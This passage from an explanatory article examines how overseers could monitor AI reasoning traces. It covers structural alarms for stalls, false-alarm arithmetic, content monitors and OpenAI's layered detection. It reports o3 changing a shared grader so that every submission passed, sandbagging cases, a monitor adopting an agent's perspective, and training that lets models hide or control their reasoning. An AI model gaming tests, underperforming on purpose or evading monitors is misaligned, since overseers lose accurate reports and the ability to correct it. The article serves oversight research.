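Both methods work on finished traces. Jiang and colleagues begin with a sketch of the whole trace, and Banfi and colleagues recommend theirs for offline use. Their average trace has 62 steps, which gives 1,891 pairs to compare, and labelling one trace took 2.28 minutes on a consumer graphics card. They estimate that a data-centre chip would take about seven seconds.

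Even with faster chips, an overseer couldn't have the complete graph while the model is still writing, because some of its information depends on the finished trace. The network's inputs include each step's position divided by the total number of steps, which isn't known until the end. Planning steps also stand out partly because many later steps link back to them, and an overseer can't see those links when the model writes its plan.

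An overseer could redraw the graph every few hundred words and train a predictor on these unfinished graphs, but neither study tried this. The predictor would also need different labels, because a model that misreads the question can reach a wrong answer without ever looking stuck. To build an alarm for stalls or loops, researchers would have to mark where each one began and measure how soon afterwards the alarm went off.

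Each new model may also need its own predictor. When Banfi and colleagues trained the network on traces from the first DeepSeek model and tested it on MiMo's, its macro F1 score was 50.0. The score was higher, at 60.7, when they trained it on MiMo's traces and tested it on DeepSeek's.

### Hard problems look like trouble

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which were of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens. Within each type, the problems that took people longer also took models more tokens. The same pattern held across types. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

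Fedorenko calls the convergence striking, but it is limited evidence that models search as people do. Harder problems often require more steps from any solver, and two solvers can distribute the same total effort quite differently. The result is more useful to an overseer as a warning that a long trace may only mean the problem is hard. The same is probably true of a heavily branched trace.

Problem difficulty can make branching correlate with error even when branching does no harm. In the invented figures below, 10% of answers to easy problems and 50% of answers to hard ones are wrong, whether or not the trace branches heavily.

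| Problems | Wrong answers in heavily branched traces | Wrong answers in other traces |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easy | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| 500 hard | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 155 of 350 (44%) | 145 of 650 (22%) |

Across all problems, heavily branched traces are wrong twice as often as the rest. An alarm based on branching would appear to work, but it would only be detecting hard problems.

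Something like this could explain part of the predictors' success. Jiang and colleagues' trees contain a lot of information about the problem itself. For one model, the network used the tree to classify traces as coming from MATH or GPQA with 83.5% accuracy, while length did no better than chance. The tree's biggest advantage in predicting correctness was on MMLU-Pro, which mixes many subjects, so the network may have learned which subjects are hard for the models.

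The best way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare several traces of the same problem. Both teams did this when they used their predictors to choose among a model's attempts. Banfi and colleagues had their network choose among five attempts at each MMLU-Pro question. Its choice was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a random choice and 68.3% for a perfect chooser. Structure therefore carries some information beyond the difficulty of the question.

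It is less clear how much structural signs add to simpler ones. The network beat the next best single method by 2.9 points, or about five questions if the test used the 180 that the researchers had held out. Jiang and colleagues had their network choose among ten attempts at programming problems. It beat picking the shortest attempt by 4.6 points for one model and 5.3 for another. The reported percentages fit test sets of 65 and 57 problems, which would make the lead three problems each time.

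The MIT result suggests that a trace's length relative to the problem's difficulty is a better warning sign than length alone. An overseer could estimate the expected length from human solving times or the model's earlier traces on similar problems, and flag only traces that exceed it. This would be hardest on new kinds of problem, where the overseer has little to compare with and a stall may be most likely.

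### What false alarms cost

Most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if it looks accurate, because most traces are fine. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces and 50 of them stall. An alarm that catches 80% of the stalls and wrongly flags 10% of the other traces would flag 40 stalled traces and 95 fine ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
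| Stalled | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not stalled | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. If 10 traces in 1,000 stalled, the same alarm would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its alarms would be right.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the overseer responds to an alarm. There are 95 false alarms for every 40 true ones, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the gain from a true alarm is more than about 2.4 times the loss from a false one.

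| Response | Effect on the 40 stalled traces | Effect on the 95 healthy traces |
|---|---|---|
| Log the trace | Someone can study it later | Someone spends time on it for nothing |
| Prompt the model to re-plan | It may find a better approach | It may drop a good approach |
| Restart | It gets a fresh attempt | It loses all its work so far |
| Stop | It wastes no more tokens | It never gives an answer |

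Logging the flagged traces takes little effort. If someone needs two minutes to check each trace, the false alarms take a little over three hours in total. Stopping the traces would do more harm. If each stalled trace would have wasted another 20,000 tokens, and 80% of the healthy ones would have ended in a correct answer, stopping all 135 would save 800,000 tokens but lose 76 correct answers, which few users would accept.

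Prompting the model to re-plan is in between. Prompts to reconsider have helped in some experiments, but early reasoning models already tended to abandon good lines of reasoning too soon, and a false alarm would encourage this. Restarting makes more sense early in a trace, when little work would be lost, although an alarm at that point is based on less evidence.

An alarm that runs while the model is writing also has many chances to go off by mistake. If it checks a healthy trace ten times, with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time, it will go off at least once in 65% of healthy traces. Successive checks on one trace are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be lower. But a false-alarm rate measured once on finished traces is a poor guide to how often a live alarm would interrupt.

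### Tools for checking an alarm

Someone has to look at the flagged traces, some of which run to tens of thousands of tokens. ReasoningLens, an open-source tool from Zhang and colleagues that turns traces into graphs, is meant to make this faster. It shows strategic moves, such as splitting up a problem or backtracking, on one level and routine work on the level below. A user can point at a node to see the text behind it. The tool also checks the trace for errors, can call outside software to check a doubtful step, and suggests remedies from a stored collection. Given many traces from one model, it produces a profile of the model's habits.

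Zhang and colleagues tested the tool's error detection on 130 human-reviewed traces in which GPT-5.4 had planted errors. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro reading the traces, the tool scored 87.0 out of 100 for overthinking, which includes circular loops and repeated checks. It scored 60.3 for logical errors and missed just over half of them. With the weakest of the five models they tried, the score for logical errors fell to 34.6, while the score for overthinking stayed above 80.

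A tool that reads the text seems to spot repetition more easily than bad logic, as did a network given only the links. Because the researchers planted errors in these traces, the scores don't measure how often the tool would wrongly flag a sound one. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own.

### A tidy trace with a bad aim

A structural alarm detects reasoning that is going badly, so it cannot detect reasoning that is going well towards something the user would never have agreed to. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a programming contest problem. The model found that it shared a software library with the grader and changed the scoring function to always give a passing grade. It wrote in its trace that the official scorer "will believe every submission is correct".

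The model searched very efficiently, finding an operator that led straight to a high score. A search graph of the trace might have no loops, few branches and a clear path from each step to that goal. But every model that Hall and Thompson asked to read the trace recognised the cheating from what the text said.

The example comes from a collection of agent transcripts from METR, which evaluates AI models. People had labelled some of the transcripts for misbehaviour, and Hall and Thompson tested how well five AI models could find the same cases. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking, meaning attempts to cheat on a task, and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging cases are somewhat artificial, because researchers typically made them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing those instructions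 out of its reasoning.

Content monitors, like structural ones, raise many false alarms for each real catch when misbehaviour is rare. In the earlier illustration, an auditor that caught 80% of 50 bad traces and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for settings where catching nearly every case is vital.

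A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be persuaded by it. When METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents, it used AI models to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. It found that one of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. Structural monitoring has an advantage here, because a network given only nodes and links can't be persuaded in this way. The advantage is incomplete, though, because a language model must first read the text to draw the links.

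### How OpenAI monitors its models

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four successive automated layers of detection: activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs; a reviewer model; an investigating agent; and a further automated investigation. People then respond. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during both training and internal use among the company's main ways of measuring alignment.

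None of the listed layers is devoted to the structure of the reasoning, though a reviewer that reads a trace could well notice that the agent is repeating the same steps. The layers are meant to catch misalignment and unauthorised behaviour, and structure is a poor guide to either. Stalls and loops mostly affect cost and reliability, and a company might handle them with separate software.

Layering monitors can make a mediocre structural alarm useful. Suppose a slower monitor reads only the 135 of 1,000 traces that the alarm flagged, and confirms 90% of the real stalls and 10% of the false alarms. It would pass on 36 stalls and about 10 healthy traces, so nearly 80% of the final alarms would be right.

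This arrangement works for detecting stalls but would be dangerous as a filter for misbehaviour. The o3 trace might never have set off the structural alarm, and then it would never have reached the content monitor, which could interpret it. A content monitor therefore needs a way to select traces that doesn't depend on the structural alarm.

### Training models to show approved structure

If certain structures go with success, a developer may be tempted to reward them. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues did this by training a program to judge which of two traces shows better reasoning, then using its scores as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. This improved results by up to 3.9% across a range of tasks.

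The judge was trained on about 103,000 pairs of traces, all with correct answers, which kept it from simply rewarding correctness a second time. But its training data therefore included no orderly traces that led to wrong answers, the kind an overseer most needs to recognise.

*CEDAR-GRPO* added two narrower rewards, one for covering the evidence and one for reasoning from it to an explanation, both scored by another language model. The researchers chose these qualities partly because a model can't easily fake them by writing more or hedging. On 11 kinds of task outside the training, the trained models' accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher than the original models' and 2.7 points higher than that of models rewarded only for correct answers. Five other measures of the reasoning, which carried no reward, also improved, so the models probably learned more than how to get high scores from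 the judge.

These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they don't show that structure still predicts failure after such training. A model can earn a reward for early planning by writing a plan and then ignoring it, and it can avoid a penalty for backtracking by no longer announcing when it changes course. A visible sign can easily stop correlating with performance, as the word "wait" did during reinforcement learning.

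The loss could also be mistaken for progress. Suppose training against branching leaves the number of stalls unchanged, but the alarm then catches only 20% of them and wrongly flags 5% of healthy traces. The alarm would go off about 58 times in 1,000 traces instead of 135. An overseer who counted alarms would think the model had improved, although 40 stalls would go unnoticed instead of 10.

OpenAI has said that it won't put direct pressure on the traces of its leading models, but ordinary training may also make those traces less useful for monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and other OpenAI researchers report that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can each increase a model's control over its trace. This complicates the company's finding in March that control fell sharply during the reinforcement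 learning of one small model. Better base models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call control and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for how well an overseer can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models become more intelligent.

A developer could try to get both benefits by rewarding some structural signs and reserving others for the alarm. This would work only if the signs were fairly independent, and the evidence so far suggests they aren't. When Banfi and colleagues ranked attempts at the same question, the ranking based on the graph correlated at more than 0.4 with a ranking by length. Even a simple reward for shorter traces might therefore change the signs the alarm relies on.
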